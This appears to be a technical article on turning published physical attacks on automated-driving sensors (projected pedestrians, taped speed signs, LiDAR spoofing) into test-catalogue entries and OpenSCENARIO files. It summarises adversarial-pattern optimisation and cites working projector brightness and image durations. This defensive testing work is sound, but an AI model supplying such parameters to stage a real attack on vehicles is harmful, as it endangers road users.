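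When a pedestrian is projected onto a wall or road, the camera correctly records the light reflected from that surface, but the software mistakes a flat picture for a person. JAMA has several related rows, including patterns that light creates on smoke and reflections on the shiny side of a tank lorry. Projections could therefore be grouped with these in a class of false scenes, in which the sensor signal is normal but the scene contains an image of something absent. LiDAR should detect no body at the pedestrian's apparent position, so this class is a good test of whether the ADS compares data from its sensors properly.

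The altered sign fits JAMA's matrix worst. JAMA rates dirt or an object covering a sign as having a large effect, but counts only a false negative, meaning that the ADS misses the sign. That would be correct if McAfee's tape had only hidden the number, but the camera system read 35 as 85, so it missed the true limit and detected one that did not exist. The matrix has a column for errors of type, where JAMA counts an error in the pattern of a lane line (single, double and so on) as a false positive. A catalogue could treat a misread sign the same way, without adding a new kind of error.

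### Patterns that leave the signal normal

A new row would still not solve the main difficulty with altered signs. Some patterns mislead one classifier although the image has normal brightness, contrast and sharpness. Chi, Msahli and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World*, describe how an attacker finds such a pattern. Let F(x; θ) be the output of a neural network for an image x, with θ standing for everything the network has learned. The attacker adds a change δ to the image and solves

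minimise L(F(x + δ; θ), t) over δ, subject to d(x, x + δ) < ε.

Here t is the wrong answer the attacker wants, and L measures how far the output is from t. The distance d between the original and the altered image has to stay below the limit ε, which keeps the two images close. The calculation does not require a weak signal or strong noise.

For physical signs, the search can also keep to patterns that a printer can produce. Zhao and colleagues describe a method by Eykholt and colleagues that minimises three terms together. One limits the size of the change within a chosen part of the sign, another penalises colours that are hard to print, and the third measures the attack's average failure over many views of the sign. The method produces black-and-white stickers that a camera records as easily as the rest of the sign.

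In JAMA's terms, the stickers change the target signal because they change the light leaving the sign. But this does not produce a low S/N or D/U, and a check for a dirty lens or an overexposed image would find nothing wrong.

The camera matrix has a column named "not in learning data", but these patterns fit it poorly. Judging by the order of the headings, the column covers objects that the software fails to classify at all, while wrong classifications have a separate column. It also describes a different weakness, since a classifier may fail on an unfamiliar foreign sign because its training pictures contained nothing similar. An attacker finds a pattern by searching for an error, and can search again after the manufacturer adds that pattern to the training pictures.

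The rule that causes in one column are interchangeable fails here too. With blinding, a tester can measure the light at the lens and reasonably expect more light to be worse. But two stickers with the same area, contrast and position may have entirely different effects, and the larger of two may be harmless. The tester therefore cannot pick the most severe pattern from physical measurements.

These patterns need their own effect class, in which the signal is normal but the classification is wrong. For attacks in this class, the tester has to search for the worst pattern separately for each ADS. To assign an attack to the class, a tester could compare the brightness, contrast and sharpness of the altered sign with those of clean signs, then show the same images to a second classifier. If the measurements are normal and only one classifier fails, the error probably comes from how the pattern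 interacts with that classifier. A projected pedestrian would probably fool both classifiers, because it looks like a pedestrian.

The class also covers sensors other than cameras. Chi and colleagues include objects that attackers design by computer and 3D-print. A LiDAR could measure every point on such an object correctly while the software still failed to recognise it as an obstacle.

### Sorting by access, component or consequence

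Surveys usually sort attacks in other ways. Chi and colleagues label each of 51 published attacks by whether the attacker acts on the vehicle's sensors or on the environment, whether the attack exploits a sensor or a neural network, which of 11 perception tasks it disturbs, and which of eight forms it takes, such as a sticker or sound waves. They do not sort attacks by their consequence on the road, which is the natural order for a hazard analysis. The next table applies the first two labels and adds a possible consequence. The assignments are again illustrative.

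| Attack | Attacker acts on | Weak component | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding a camera | Vehicle's sensor | Camera | Collision with a missed object |
| Injecting LiDAR points | Vehicle's sensor | LiDAR | Braking for nothing |
| Removing LiDAR points with a laser | Vehicle's sensor | LiDAR | Collision with a missed object |
| Projecting a pedestrian | Environment | Neural network | Braking for nothing |
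| Altering a sign | Environment | Neural network | Excessive speed |

Sorting these five attacks by access or by component gives the same two groups. The two criteria can give different groupings for other attacks, such as covering an obstacle with dark material, where the attacker changes the environment but exploits a limit of the LiDAR.

Sorting by access is most useful for preparing a test and judging how easy the attack would be. An attack on a sensor may require a device that follows a moving car, while an attack on the environment can be set up at the roadside. Sorting by access is a poor way to decide how many tests are necessary, because it groups stickers with projected pedestrians, although the two need different equipment and measurements.

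Sorting attacks by the component they affect shows whether the sensor's supplier or the team that trained the software should investigate a failure, and which attacks suit a component test. An approval authority may find this sorting hard to use, because it requires knowledge of the vehicle's internals and a failure can involve both the sensor and the software.

Chi and colleagues recommend sorting attacks first by access, then by component, task and form. They plotted the papers by label and gave priority to the labels that divided the papers most clearly and evenly. This is a reasonable way to organise the literature, but the result depends on what researchers publish. Even when the papers divide evenly, attacks in the same group may need different tests.

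Consequences matter most when the tester chooses a base scenario and a criterion for passing. Testing an attack that hides objects requires a real object in the vehicle's path, while testing one that creates false objects requires a clear road and usually a car close behind, because sudden braking does little harm on an empty road. Sorting by consequence has a weakness, because one attack can have several. A laser that injects points might cause braking in one run and a swerve in the next, so a tester may not know where to file the attack until after the test.

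Effect classes are better for deciding which attacks can replace one another in tests. JAMA has 58 combinations of road layout, vehicle manoeuvre and other traffic for encounters between two vehicles, and it adds perception disturbances to such situations. Pairing each of the 51 attacks with each combination would give 2,958 pairs, before varying any parameters. Using one representative from each of five effect classes would give 290. The actual reduction would be smaller, because many pairs make no sense and a class of classifier patterns needs far more than one representative.

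Sorting by effect can also produce surprising groups. Chi and colleagues report that strong sound waves can shake a sensor and blur its data. The closest cause in JAMA's camera matrix is periodic vibration, such as that from tyre chains, and the only errors listed are in position or velocity. A survey would group the sound attack with others that use unusual equipment, but a tester could start with the vibration test and then check whether sound produces frequencies that chains do not.

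A tester can simulate an attack's effect before trying the attack itself. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Validation for Automated Driving Systems* applies a similar idea to perception failures that don't involve an attacker. It defines generic insufficiencies by their impact on perception, independently of sensor technology, and treats technology-specific ones separately. With this method, a tester could delete a pedestrian from the list of detected objects for two seconds and see whether the vehicle still stops in time. That would show how much harm a successful attack could do, but the tester would still need the real lamp or laser to learn whether the attack can prevent the pedestrian from being detected for that long.

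## From a threat analysis to a catalogue entry

Manufacturers already have to identify possible attacks on their vehicles, and ISO/SAE 21434 describes a procedure for this called threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). TARA produces a rated list of attacks, but turning one of them into a driving test requires information that the procedure does not collect.

### The steps of a TARA

Engineers first define the item they want to analyse, including its boundary, functions, components and security assumptions. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) lists six activities that follow. The right-hand column of the table gives an invented example in which the item is the automatic braking of an ADS.

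| Activity | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Asset identification | Things worth protecting, the property each must keep (such as integrity or availability), and the damage if it loses that property | The camera data must be correct; otherwise the car may brake hard on an empty road and another car may hit it from behind |
| Threat scenario identification | A possible cause of the damage | Somebody projects a pedestrian onto the road |
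| Impact rating | Negligible, moderate, major or severe, for safety, finances, operation and privacy | Safety: major |
| Attack path analysis | The attacker's steps | Set up a projector, wait for a car, switch the projector on |
| Attack feasibility rating | Very low, low, medium or high | High |
| Risk value determination | A number from 1 (lowest) to 5 | 4 |

The standard prescribes the activities, but engineers decide what separates one rating from the next. They can rate feasibility by adding up points for the attacker's effort. In the scheme of the EVITA research project, which Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe, the projector attack might score 1 point for up to a week of preparation, 0 for a layman's skill, 0 for publicly available knowledge, 1 for brief access to a few targets and 4 for easily obtained equipment. The total of 6 falls in the lowest band of effort (0–9), so the attack gets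 the highest feasibility rating. If the attack required an expert, the total would rise to 12 and the feasibility rating would drop by one step.

The skill an attacker needs depends on what they project. Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, rated published attacks on vehicle cameras by the criteria of ISO/SAE 21434. They gave two projector attacks the maximum risk value of 5, although both require an expert and specialised equipment. Calculating a pattern to mislead a particular classifier probably does require expertise, but projecting an ordinary picture of a person does not, so a catalogue should treat these as two separate attacks.

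### What a driving test needs besides a rating

The distance in a TARA is usually the attacker's distance from the vehicle. Kühr and colleagues use it to rate the attacker's window of opportunity, and give it as under 10 m for one projector attack and under 100 m for the other. A tester also needs to know how far the car is from the projected image when the image appears, which can be a very different distance.

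Timing raises a similar problem. In a TARA, time means the days or months an attacker needs to find and exploit a weakness, but in a driving test, tenths of a second can determine whether the camera software registers the image.

In a threat analysis, traffic appears only in the description of the damage, and only roughly. "Collision from behind" implies a following car but gives no gap or speed. Engineers may never mention the weather, because a rating does not require it. They also describe the damage that must not happen, but a tester needs a full pass criterion, which specifies whether the ADS may slow down gently when it detects the image or must drive on as if nothing were there.

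The same line in a TARA could therefore lead to two different tests. In one, the image appears for a tenth of a second, 100 m ahead on an empty road. In the other, it stays on for five seconds, 30 m ahead, with a lorry close behind. Any ADS might pass the first, easier test, and a manufacturer that ran only that one could truthfully report that it had tested the threat.

*SoK* (Reiter, 2025) offers a way to find the conditions that matter. The survey maps how an error caused by a sensor attack passes from perception and localisation to planning and control, and the conditions under which it reaches each stage and finally affects the vehicle's movement. For a projected pedestrian, these conditions might be that the software detects the figure in several successive frames and that the ADS does not reject it for lack of a matching radar echo. The analysis also found 12 overlooked attack routes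 through interactions between modules, and a proof-of-concept experiment confirmed several of them. The framework is mainly qualitative, so it is more useful for choosing which parameters to vary than for setting their ranges.

### Linking attacks to safety goals with SaSeVAL

Wolschke, Sangchoolie and colleagues (2021), in *SaSeVAL*, combine threat analysis with hazard analysis, in which safety engineers work out what could happen if a function fails. Their method has four steps:

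1. Engineers build a threat library. They choose driving scenarios, identify threats to the assets in each, and sort the threats with Microsoft's STRIDE scheme, whose types include spoofing, tampering and denial of service. Each type corresponds to several kinds of attack.
2. They identify safety concerns by taking each function through eight failure modes: no, unintended, too early, too late, less, more, inverted and intermittent. They rate each hazard by exposure, severity and controllability, which gives a safety integrity level from A to D, and formulate safety goals.
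3. They write attack descriptions. Each contains the safety goal at stake, the threat, a precondition, the protective measures they expect, and the signs that the attack has succeeded or failed.
4. They implement the attack for a particular vehicle, a step that Wolschke and colleagues leave outside their paper.

The engineers then check the library for threats that have no attack description. For each one, they either add a description or write down why the threat does not apply. This is a good rule for a catalogue too, because readers can see what was left out and dispute the reason.

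One of the two use cases is an automated vehicle approaching roadworks. A roadside unit warns it by radio, and the vehicle should hand control back to the driver. The team analysed three functions, made 29 hazard ratings, derived six safety goals and wrote 23 attack descriptions. In one of these attacks, an attacker with a valid sender identity floods the receiver with messages. The other use case is a smartphone app that unlocks a car over Bluetooth. For this, the team derived four safety goals and described 27 attacks that could affect safety and two that concern privacy.

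Both use cases cover radio links, networks and control units. Neither includes an attack on a camera, LiDAR or radar, although the introduction mentions cameras as part of the growing attack surface. The method could handle such an attack. Applying the failure mode "unintended" to automatic braking gives the hazard of braking when there is no obstacle, and the safety goal could be to avoid hard braking in that case. An engineer could then link the projected pedestrian to that goal.

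The descriptions would still need more detail for a driving test. The flooding attack's only precondition is that the vehicle is approaching the roadworks, and no speed or distance is specified. The attack counts as successful if the service shuts down, but that does not show whether the car drives into the roadworks. Wolschke and colleagues considered specifying how quickly the system must react, but found that such times could be hard to determine and specified the situation instead. A physical test needs both the situation and the required reaction time, because even a correct reaction can come too late.

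### From attack trees to test scripts

An attack tree has the attacker's goal at its root and the ways of reaching it on its branches. Marksteiner, Schmittner and colleagues (2023), in *From TARA to Test*, generate such trees from a threat model and turn each path into a test scenario. They treat the tree as a labelled transition system, which consists of a set of states Q, a set of labels Σ and transitions of the form

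q —σ→ q′, where q and q′ are in Q and σ is in Σ.

A state is something the attacker has achieved, such as access to the infotainment system, and a label is the action that leads to the next state. Software follows a path from the entry point to the goal and lists the labels in order. This list is the scenario. It contains no details of any particular vehicle, and testers add those later.

In the case study, threat-modelling software found 103 threats. One path led from a wireless connection through the infotainment system to the vehicle's internal network, where false messages changed the speed on the dashboard. The case study again covers networks and control units, but not sensors.

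Physical attacks fit a list of the attacker's actions less well. In the projector example, the attacker only sets up a projector and switches it on. For the attack to work, the camera software then has to detect a person, the ADS has to brake, and the following car has to be too close to stop. These transitions depend on distance, speed and light, so the labels would have to include conditions as well as actions.

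An earlier paper with the same first author, *A Process to Facilitate Automated Automotive Cybersecurity Testing* (Marksteiner, Marko and colleagues, 2021), recommends checking a new test script on one configuration where the attack should succeed, one where it should fail, and several borderline cases. For the projector, this would mean that before testing an ADS, testers show the image to a camera system known to react to it. If that system ignores the image, the projector may be too weak, and a pass by the ADS would be poor evidence that it resists the attack.

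*STAF* (Khule, Marksteiner and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to write the test scripts. The software passes an attack tree to a model and retrieves documents on automotive security. The model writes tests in Python, then a model reviews and improves them in up to four rounds. The team scored three scripts from each set-up by hand, from 0 to 10, for how well they matched the threat, whether they ran and how complete they were. With GPT-4.1, the average score rose from 7.17 without STAF to 9.11 with it, and the number of distinct tests rose from 9 to 22.

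Averages can mislead. With another model, DeepSeek-V3, the average rose from 5.11 to 5.50, but none of the scripts scored with STAF could run, because the model had left placeholders in the code. A test that can't run is useless however well it matches the threat, so a script should be scored on other criteria only if it runs.

STAF covers only networks and control units. Its case study is a battery management system in which an attacker intercepts and alters diagnostic messages. Khule and colleagues exclude tests that involve physical tampering, arguing that automated cybersecurity testing does not include physical attacks. They also found that attack trees lack basic details such as network addresses, so people have to edit the scripts. Newer language models would probably write better code, but they would still lack the details needed for a projector attack if the tree did not specify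 distance or brightness. A model could invent plausible values, which a reader of the script might mistake for measurements.

Fraunhofer IEM, a German research institute, describes a similar method with an example closer to driving. Its researchers model an automatic emergency braking system, derive test cases from a hazard analysis and a TARA, and use these cases to configure and run tests of real or simulated components in simulated surroundings. Such braking depends on sensors, so a camera attack would be a natural addition to the example.

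### The fields of an entry

The fields proposed below combine the results of a TARA and a hazard analysis with the information needed for a driving test.

- The source is the publication, incident or threat analysis that revealed the attack.
- The attacked sensor usually corresponds to an asset in the TARA.
- The effect class has no counterpart in the TARA, so the compiler has to assign it.
- The attacker's position and equipment class come from the feasibility rating. Equipment is standard, specialised, bespoke or, for several custom-made devices, multiple bespoke.
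- The artefact or signal parameters, with their ranges, describe the tape, image, laser pulse or light that reaches the vehicle.
- The base scenario fixes the road, speeds, other traffic, weather and light.
- The trigger and duration define when the attack starts and how long it lasts.
- The pass criterion turns the safety goal into something a tester can measure.
- The evidence states for each value whether it comes from a measurement or from judgement.
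- The version identifies the text of the entry that a tester used.

The attack's trigger needs particular care. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), researchers projected false lane lines in front of small self-driving vehicles. They calculated where a vehicle would be after five seconds, put the projector there, switched it on at the five-second mark and left it on for eight seconds. This works on a short track with a repeatable speed, but a full-size ADS may approach at a different speed in each run, so the image would appear at a different distance. Starting the attack when the vehicle reaches a set position, or a set travel time from the image, is more reliable.

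The hardware and software configuration of the vehicle under test, including its software version, belongs in the test report, not in the catalogue entry. An entry corresponds to what Marksteiner, Marko and colleagues call a test scenario, which applies to many systems. They include the configuration in the test case, which applies to one system.

### A completed record for a projected pedestrian

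Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, tested projected and displayed images on two driver-assistance systems, the Mobileye 630 and the one in a Tesla Model X. The record below uses their attack. "Measured" marks values that a published experiment supports, and "judgement" marks values chosen for illustration.

| Field | Value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Nassi and colleagues | Publication |
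| Attacked sensor | Forward-facing camera | Measured |
| Effect class | False scene: normal signal, image of an absent person | Judgement |
| Attacker's position | At the roadside or on a drone, 5–20 m from the image | Judgement |
| Equipment class | Specialised: portable projector for a few hundred dollars | Price from the experiments; class is judgement |
| Projector | 100 lumens or more, at least 854 × 480 pixels | Lower limits from the experiments |
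| Light on the image area | 10–500 lux | Judgement |
| Image | Adult, standing or walking, apparent height 1.5–1.9 m | Pedestrian from the experiments; pose and height are judgement |
| Base scenario: surroundings | Night, no street lights, dry and straight two-lane road without pedestrians | Night from the experiments; the rest is judgement |
| Base scenario: traffic | ADS at 30–80 km/h, another car 1–2 s behind | Judgement |
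| Trigger | ADS is 2–4 s from the image | Judgement |
| Duration | 0.125–5 s | Lower limit measured, but not for this exact case; upper limit is judgement |
| Pass criterion | No collision, and no braking harder than 3 m/s² | Judgement |
| Version | 0.1, draft | Not applicable |

The published durations do not quite agree. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* says 0.42 seconds is enough for the Tesla and 0.125 seconds for the Mobileye. On their project page, however, Nassi and colleagues report that a Tesla stopped for a stop sign shown on a digital billboard for 0.125 seconds. The shorter time is the more cautious lower limit, though a result for a sign on a billboard may not carry over to a pedestrian in a dimmer projection. Kaspersky relates the thresholds to a speed of 60 km/h, at which a car covers about 2 m in 0.125 seconds and 7 m in 0.42 seconds.

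The projector values come from Ben-Gurion University's *How a $300 projector can fool Tesla’s Autopilot*. Several models costing $200–300 worked, one of them rated at only 100 lumens. The rating alone is not enough information to reproduce the attack, because the brightness of the image also depends on its size. Spread evenly over 2 m², 100 lumens give 50 lux. If the attacker stretches the figure over 8 m² of road so that it looks upright from the car, they give 12.5 lux. The record therefore includes the light that reaches the image area, which a tester can measure with a light meter. According to Machine Learning Times, the attacks worked at night, when the projections were visible. This supports the choice of a dark road but not the figure of 500 lux.

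The trigger is a time because a fixed distance would produce very different tests at different speeds. Two to four seconds correspond to 17–33 m at 30 km/h and 44–89 m at 80 km/h. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 41 m to stop from 80 km/h, so with a two-second trigger, an ADS that mistakes the figure for a person has to brake hard almost at once.

It is uncertain whether a camera would recognise the figure from 89 m. In *PHANTOM* (2025), a simulation study of images that look three-dimensional from the right angle, the attack always succeeded at 7–8 m in sunny and cloudy conditions, and in 50–100% of cases at 4–7 m in the evening and at night. The simulated cars drove at 20–50 mph (32–80 km/h), close to the range in the record. The study used a different kind of image, so its distances should not go into this entry, but they are a reason to measure the recognition distance before setting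 the trigger. At 80 km/h, a car covers 8 m in 0.36 seconds, so if the software recognised the figure only at that distance, the car would pass over it before slowing much.

The pass criterion is the most debatable value. An ADS could meet it by ignoring all pedestrians at night, so the tester should repeat the run with a real pedestrian dummy in the same place and require the ADS to stop. Nassi and colleagues suspect that the Tesla braked out of caution, treating the figure as real although its other sensors had detected nothing. A manufacturer could defend that choice, since hitting a real person is usually worse than braking for a picture. The limit of 3 m/s² allows some precautionary braking, but a car following only one second behind may have trouble even with moderate braking.

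Almost all the measured values are lower limits, such as the weakest projector or the shortest image that worked. They also come from driver-assistance systems sold around 2020, not from an ADS. If someone measures how much light a current camera needs to detect the figure, the maintainers can replace the range of 10–500 lux, change its label from "judgement" to "measured" and issue version 0.2. A vehicle that passed version 0.1 would not automatically pass the new one, so its test report has to include the version number.

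## Writing an attack scenario in OpenSCENARIO

A record like the one for the projected pedestrian still needs a person to interpret it, so an engineer has to rewrite it in a machine-readable language, such as OpenSCENARIO, before a simulator can run it hundreds of times. OpenSCENARIO's vocabulary comes from ordinary traffic. It can describe most of an attack that alters a sign, but not one that aims a laser at a LiDAR.

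### Two standards with one name

The two forms of OpenSCENARIO are separate standards, which ASAM (2026) develops in parallel. The current version of the XML form is 1.4.0, released on 19 May 2026. The domain-specific language (DSL) reached version 2.2.0 on 19 March 2026, but its higher version number does not make it the successor to the XML form. The XML form is mainly for precise, predictable scenarios. The DSL is mainly for large-scale testing, and ASAM (2026) considers it suitable for test tracks as well as simulators.

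An XML scenario lists its entities, the vehicles, pedestrians and other objects that take part. A storyboard sets out what each entity does and when. Its opening section, `Init`, gives the entities their starting positions and speeds. The stories that follow contain acts, which assign entities to manoeuvres. Within a manoeuvre, an event starts an action as soon as the conditions in its trigger are true. For the projected pedestrian, the action would switch the projector on.

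Scenario writers can declare parameters at the top of the file and vary them in a separate distribution file. They can also keep reusable parts, such as vehicles, objects and manoeuvres, in files the standard calls catalogues. These catalogues hold parts of scenarios, so they differ from an attack catalogue, which could contain several of them.

The DSL reads more like a programming language. An author declares types and states constraints with the keyword `keep`, and the software looks for values that satisfy all of them. The keyword `extend` adds fields or constraints to an existing type. A `cover` statement names a value for the software to record in each run, so testers can later see which part of its range they have tested.

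The XML form can check conditions to start an action, but ASAM's *Introduction* excludes test verdicts from the format's scope, so the tester has to write the pass criterion in a separate test specification. The DSL, by contrast, includes checks and performance measures. Both standards are in maintenance mode, in which ASAM collects change requests, so anyone who wants a standard element for attacks would have to propose it.

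### An altered sign from a sentence to one fixed case

The taped roadworks sign, for example, can be described at the functional level in one sentence: somebody has put tape on a temporary 60 km/h sign at motorway roadworks so that the 6 looks like an 8, and there is a stationary queue round the next bend.

The bend matters because on a straight road the ADS would see the queue from far away and could stop from either speed. Suppose that a noise barrier hides the last car until the ADS is 50 m away, and that the ADS reacts after one second and brakes at 6 m/s². From 60 km/h it needs about 40 m to stop. From 80 km/h it needs about 63 m, so it hits the car at about 46 km/h. These numbers are illustrative, as are the values and file names in the code below.

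At the abstract level, the DSL can express the relationships without any numbers:

```
# taped_limit_sign.osc
struct altered_sign:
    true_limit: speed
    imitated_limit: speed
    tape_length: length

scenario taped_limit_sign:
    ego: vehicle
    last_in_queue: vehicle
    sign: altered_sign
    approach_speed: speed
    start_gap: length

    keep(sign.imitated_limit > sign.true_limit)
    keep(approach_speed > sign.true_limit)
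    cover(approach_speed, unit: kph)

    do parallel:
        ego.drive() with:
            speed(approach_speed, at: start)
        last_in_queue.drive() with:
            speed(0kph)
            lane(same_as: ego, at: start)
            position(distance: start_gap, ahead_of: ego, at: start)
```

"Ego" is the usual name for the vehicle under test. The `drive` action and the modifiers `speed`, `lane` and `position` belong to the DSL's domain model, a library of ready-made types that ASAM's *8.4 Actions and modifiers* explains. The type `altered_sign` is user-defined and only holds three values, so no sign appears beside the road until somebody programs a simulator to build one from them. The first constraint rules out a clean sign, so the base scenario needs its own declaration.

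A second file narrows the abstract scenario to a logical one by adding ranges:

```
# ranges.osc
import taped_limit_sign.osc

extend taped_limit_sign:
    keep(sign.true_limit == 60kph)
    keep(sign.imitated_limit == 80kph)
    keep(sign.tape_length in [0.05m..0.15m])
    keep(approach_speed in [80kph..120kph])
    keep(start_gap == 700m)
```

The software may now choose any speed between 80 and 120 km/h. ASAM's *Annex C* also shows constraints that allow only listed values or regular steps, which make it easier to repeat a test. A third file then picks one case:

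```
# fixed_case.osc
import ranges.osc

extend taped_limit_sign:
    keep(sign.tape_length == 0.10m)
    keep(approach_speed == 100kph)
```

Each file allows a narrower range of scenarios than the one before, but even the third is not quite concrete. It doesn't specify which road the software uses or exactly where in its lane the ADS starts. An author can add constraints for these too, but the XML form is the more natural choice for a case that has to be the same in every laboratory.

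### The same case in XML

The XML version starts with a building block for the sign, stored in a catalogue file:

```xml
<Catalog name="LimitSigns">
  <MiscObject name="limit60_tape10cm" miscObjectCategory="none"
              mass="10" model3d="signs/limit60_tape10cm.gltf">
    <BoundingBox>
      <Center x="0" y="0" z="1.25"/>
      <Dimensions width="0.75" length="0.1" height="2.5"/>
    </BoundingBox>
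  </MiscObject>
</Catalog>
```

A `MiscObject` is any entity that is neither a vehicle nor a pedestrian. ASAM's *Enumeration MiscObjectCategory* lists the categories, which include poles, gantries, trees and road marks but not traffic signs, so the scenario writer has to choose `none` for a sign. The attribute `model3d` points to a 3D model of the sign with the tape already on it. The same catalogue would hold a version without tape and versions with other lengths of tape.

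The scenario file selects one of these signs through a parameter:

```xml
<ParameterDeclarations>
  <ParameterDeclaration name="signVariant" parameterType="string"
                        value="limit60_tape10cm"/>
  <ParameterDeclaration name="approachSpeed" parameterType="double"
                        value="28"/>
</ParameterDeclarations>

<!-- among the entities -->
<ScenarioObject name="LimitSign">
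  <CatalogReference catalogName="LimitSigns" entryName="$signVariant"/>
</ScenarioObject>

<!-- among the opening actions in Init -->
<Private entityRef="LimitSign">
  <PrivateAction>
    <TeleportAction>
      <Position>
        <RoadPosition roadId="1" s="800" t="-9"/>
      </Position>
    </TeleportAction>
  </PrivateAction>
</Private>
```

The XML form gives speeds in metres per second, and 28 m/s is about 100 km/h. The sign stands 800 m along the road and 9 m to the right of its reference line. Other actions in `Init` place the test vehicle and the last car in the queue, and set the approach speed.

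The tape is on the sign from the start, so this attack needs no trigger, and the storyboard can omit the story. It does need a stop trigger, such as a standstill or a collision, because the run would otherwise never end. The scenario also has to make the ADS the test vehicle's controller. ASAM's *7.4 Actions* specifies that an entity without a controller of its own keeps its speed and lane, so the vehicle would continue at 100 km/h whether or not the sign was taped.

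A distribution file turns the concrete scenario back into a logical one. The fragment omits the file header:

```xml
<ParameterValueDistribution>
  <ScenarioFile filepath="taped_limit_sign.xosc"/>
  <Deterministic>
    <DeterministicSingleParameterDistribution parameterName="approachSpeed">
      <DistributionRange stepWidth="6">
        <Range lowerLimit="22" upperLimit="34"/>
      </DistributionRange>
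    </DeterministicSingleParameterDistribution>
    <DeterministicSingleParameterDistribution parameterName="signVariant">
      <DistributionSet>
        <Element value="limit60_clean"/>
        <Element value="limit60_tape5cm"/>
        <Element value="limit60_tape10cm"/>
        <Element value="limit60_tape15cm"/>
      </DistributionSet>
    </DeterministicSingleParameterDistribution>
  </Deterministic>
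</ParameterValueDistribution>
```

The software runs every combination of the three speeds (22, 28 and 34 m/s) and the four signs, which makes 12 concrete scenarios. The three with the clean sign are the base runs. ASAM's *9.3 Parameter value distribution file* also allows random draws from a normal, uniform or other distribution, and complete sets of values for parameters that make sense only together.

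Listing the sign models limits this approach, because a tester who wants to try 7 cm of tape first has to make another 3D model. The file therefore cannot describe the search for the worst pattern that attacks on a learned classifier require. A separate program would have to generate each pattern, save it as a model and start the next run.

An author could instead store the tape's length as a custom property of the sign and let the simulator draw the tape. *Added catalog for traffic signs*, a set of test data that Cantero contributed to an open-source project in 2022, uses properties similarly for clean signs. Its `MiscObject`, also of category `none`, has properties for the sign's type and subtype, which default to 274 and 50. A scenario that refers to the sign changes the subtype to 60.

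Properties are a risky way to describe attacks, however, because ASAM's *6.13 Properties* requires that a scenario can run even if the simulator does not support them. A simulator that does not use a property called `tape_length` may therefore show a clean sign, and the tester would record a pass against an attack that never took place. Using a 3D model does not fully prevent this, because a simulator may also ignore `model3d`, according to ASAM's *7.2 Storyboard and entities*. The tester should save a camera image from every attack run and check that the tape is visible.

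### The road, the surface and the sensor data

OpenSCENARIO describes what changes during a run. Other ASAM standards cover the fixed surroundings and the exchange of data. An altered sign involves several of these standards.

OpenDRIVE describes the road network, where a traffic sign is a `<signal>` element within a road, with a position and an orientation. ASAM's *14.1 Introduction to signals* shows how to turn a sign away from the traffic by an exact angle. The angle affects how the camera sees the tape. Since version 1.8.0, a `<semantics>` element can also record what a sign means.

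The sign's meaning in the road file should remain 60 km/h, and only its appearance should change. If an author changed the meaning to 80, an ADS that drove at 80 km/h would be obeying the law. The attack works only if the ADS gets the limit from simulated camera images. Many simulators can pass road file data straight to the driving software, and in that set-up the tape would have no effect. The author also has to prevent the simulator from drawing an ordinary sign from the road file in the same place as the altered one.

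The map stored in the ADS may differ from the road file. For example, the map would probably lack a temporary roadworks sign and might still give the normal limit of 120 km/h. The tester therefore has to decide separately what the map contains.

Version 1.4.0 of the XML form makes the roadworks easier to describe by adding lane layers, which let a road have temporary lanes as well as permanent ones. The scenario writer can then place the test vehicle and the queue in the lanes that are in use.

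OpenMATERIAL 3D supplies the physical properties of surfaces. A 3D model usually contains colours chosen to look right to people, but simulating a sensor requires data on how much light, infrared or radio energy a surface returns. According to ASAM's *5 Terms and definitions*, an author can assign a material to a whole part of a model or to single pixels of the image that covers it. With pixel-level materials, the simulator can reproduce how a road sign's sheeting reflects headlight beams back towards the car at night while ordinary black tape on the sign absorbs them, without a separate object for the tape. The use cases in ASAM's *List of tables* include changing material properties independently of the 3D model and simulating how signals travel, so a tester could also give a car body a dark coating that weakens LiDAR echoes.

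The Open Simulation Interface (OSI) defines messages between the parts of a simulation. These messages can contain the ground truth, meaning the objects in the simulated world, and the data a sensor model produces from it. An attack on a sensor creates a difference between the two, so OSI is a natural place to record whether the attack succeeded.

The table shows where each part of an attack belongs. The allocation is a proposal.

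| Part of the attack | Where the author describes it |
|---|---|
| Position, orientation and true meaning of a sign | OpenDRIVE |
| Visible shape and colour of an alteration | 3D model |
| Reflection of light, infrared and radio waves | OpenMATERIAL 3D |
| Traffic, timing and triggers | OpenSCENARIO |
| Sun, fog and rain | OpenSCENARIO |
| Lamp, projector or laser used by an attacker | Custom command or user-defined type, plus code in the simulator |
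| False or missing data from a sensor | Sensor model, with OSI for the exchange |
| Pass criterion | Test specification (XML form) or checks (DSL) |

OpenSCENARIO's coverage of light has the most gaps. In the XML form, ASAM's *Class Weather* covers the sun's position and intensity, fog, precipitation and an image of the sky. The DSL's environment has light sources in the sky, such as the sun and the moon, and ASAM's *8.10 Environment actors* describes a structure that is easy to extend. Neither description includes a spotlight or projector beside the road. The XML category `streetLamp` identifies an object as a lamp but does not define its beam.

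A scenario writer can approximate a blinding attack by parking a car at the roadside with its headlights on. This would reproduce ordinary headlight glare, but not infrared light or a narrow beam that follows the test vehicle. ASAM defines the sun's properties but leaves each simulator to interpret them, so the same file could wash out the camera image in one simulator and only brighten it in another.

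### Where the vocabulary stops for a LiDAR spoofer

At the functional level, an attacker beside a clear motorway uses a LiDAR spoofer, a laser that imitates echoes, to make the back of a car appear 12 m ahead of the ADS for two seconds. The road, the following traffic and the start of the attack are easy to write in OpenSCENARIO, but the laser and its effect on the sensor are not.

The closest standard element is `VisibilityAction`, which shows or hides an entity. Since version 1.2, an author can limit it to particular sensors in order to simulate false detections. The author places a car where the false one should appear and gives it these settings:

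```xml
<PrivateAction>
  <VisibilityAction graphics="false" sensors="true" traffic="false">
    <SensorReferenceSet>
      <SensorReference name="lidar"/>
    </SensorReferenceSet>
  </VisibilityAction>
</PrivateAction>
```

The car is now absent from the rendered image and invisible to other traffic, but the LiDAR detects it. ASAM's *Class VisibilityAction* specifies the opposite setting for every sensor not on the list, so cameras and radar do not detect the car. Setting `sensors` to `false` and leaving the car visible to other traffic simulates the removal of a real car from the LiDAR data.

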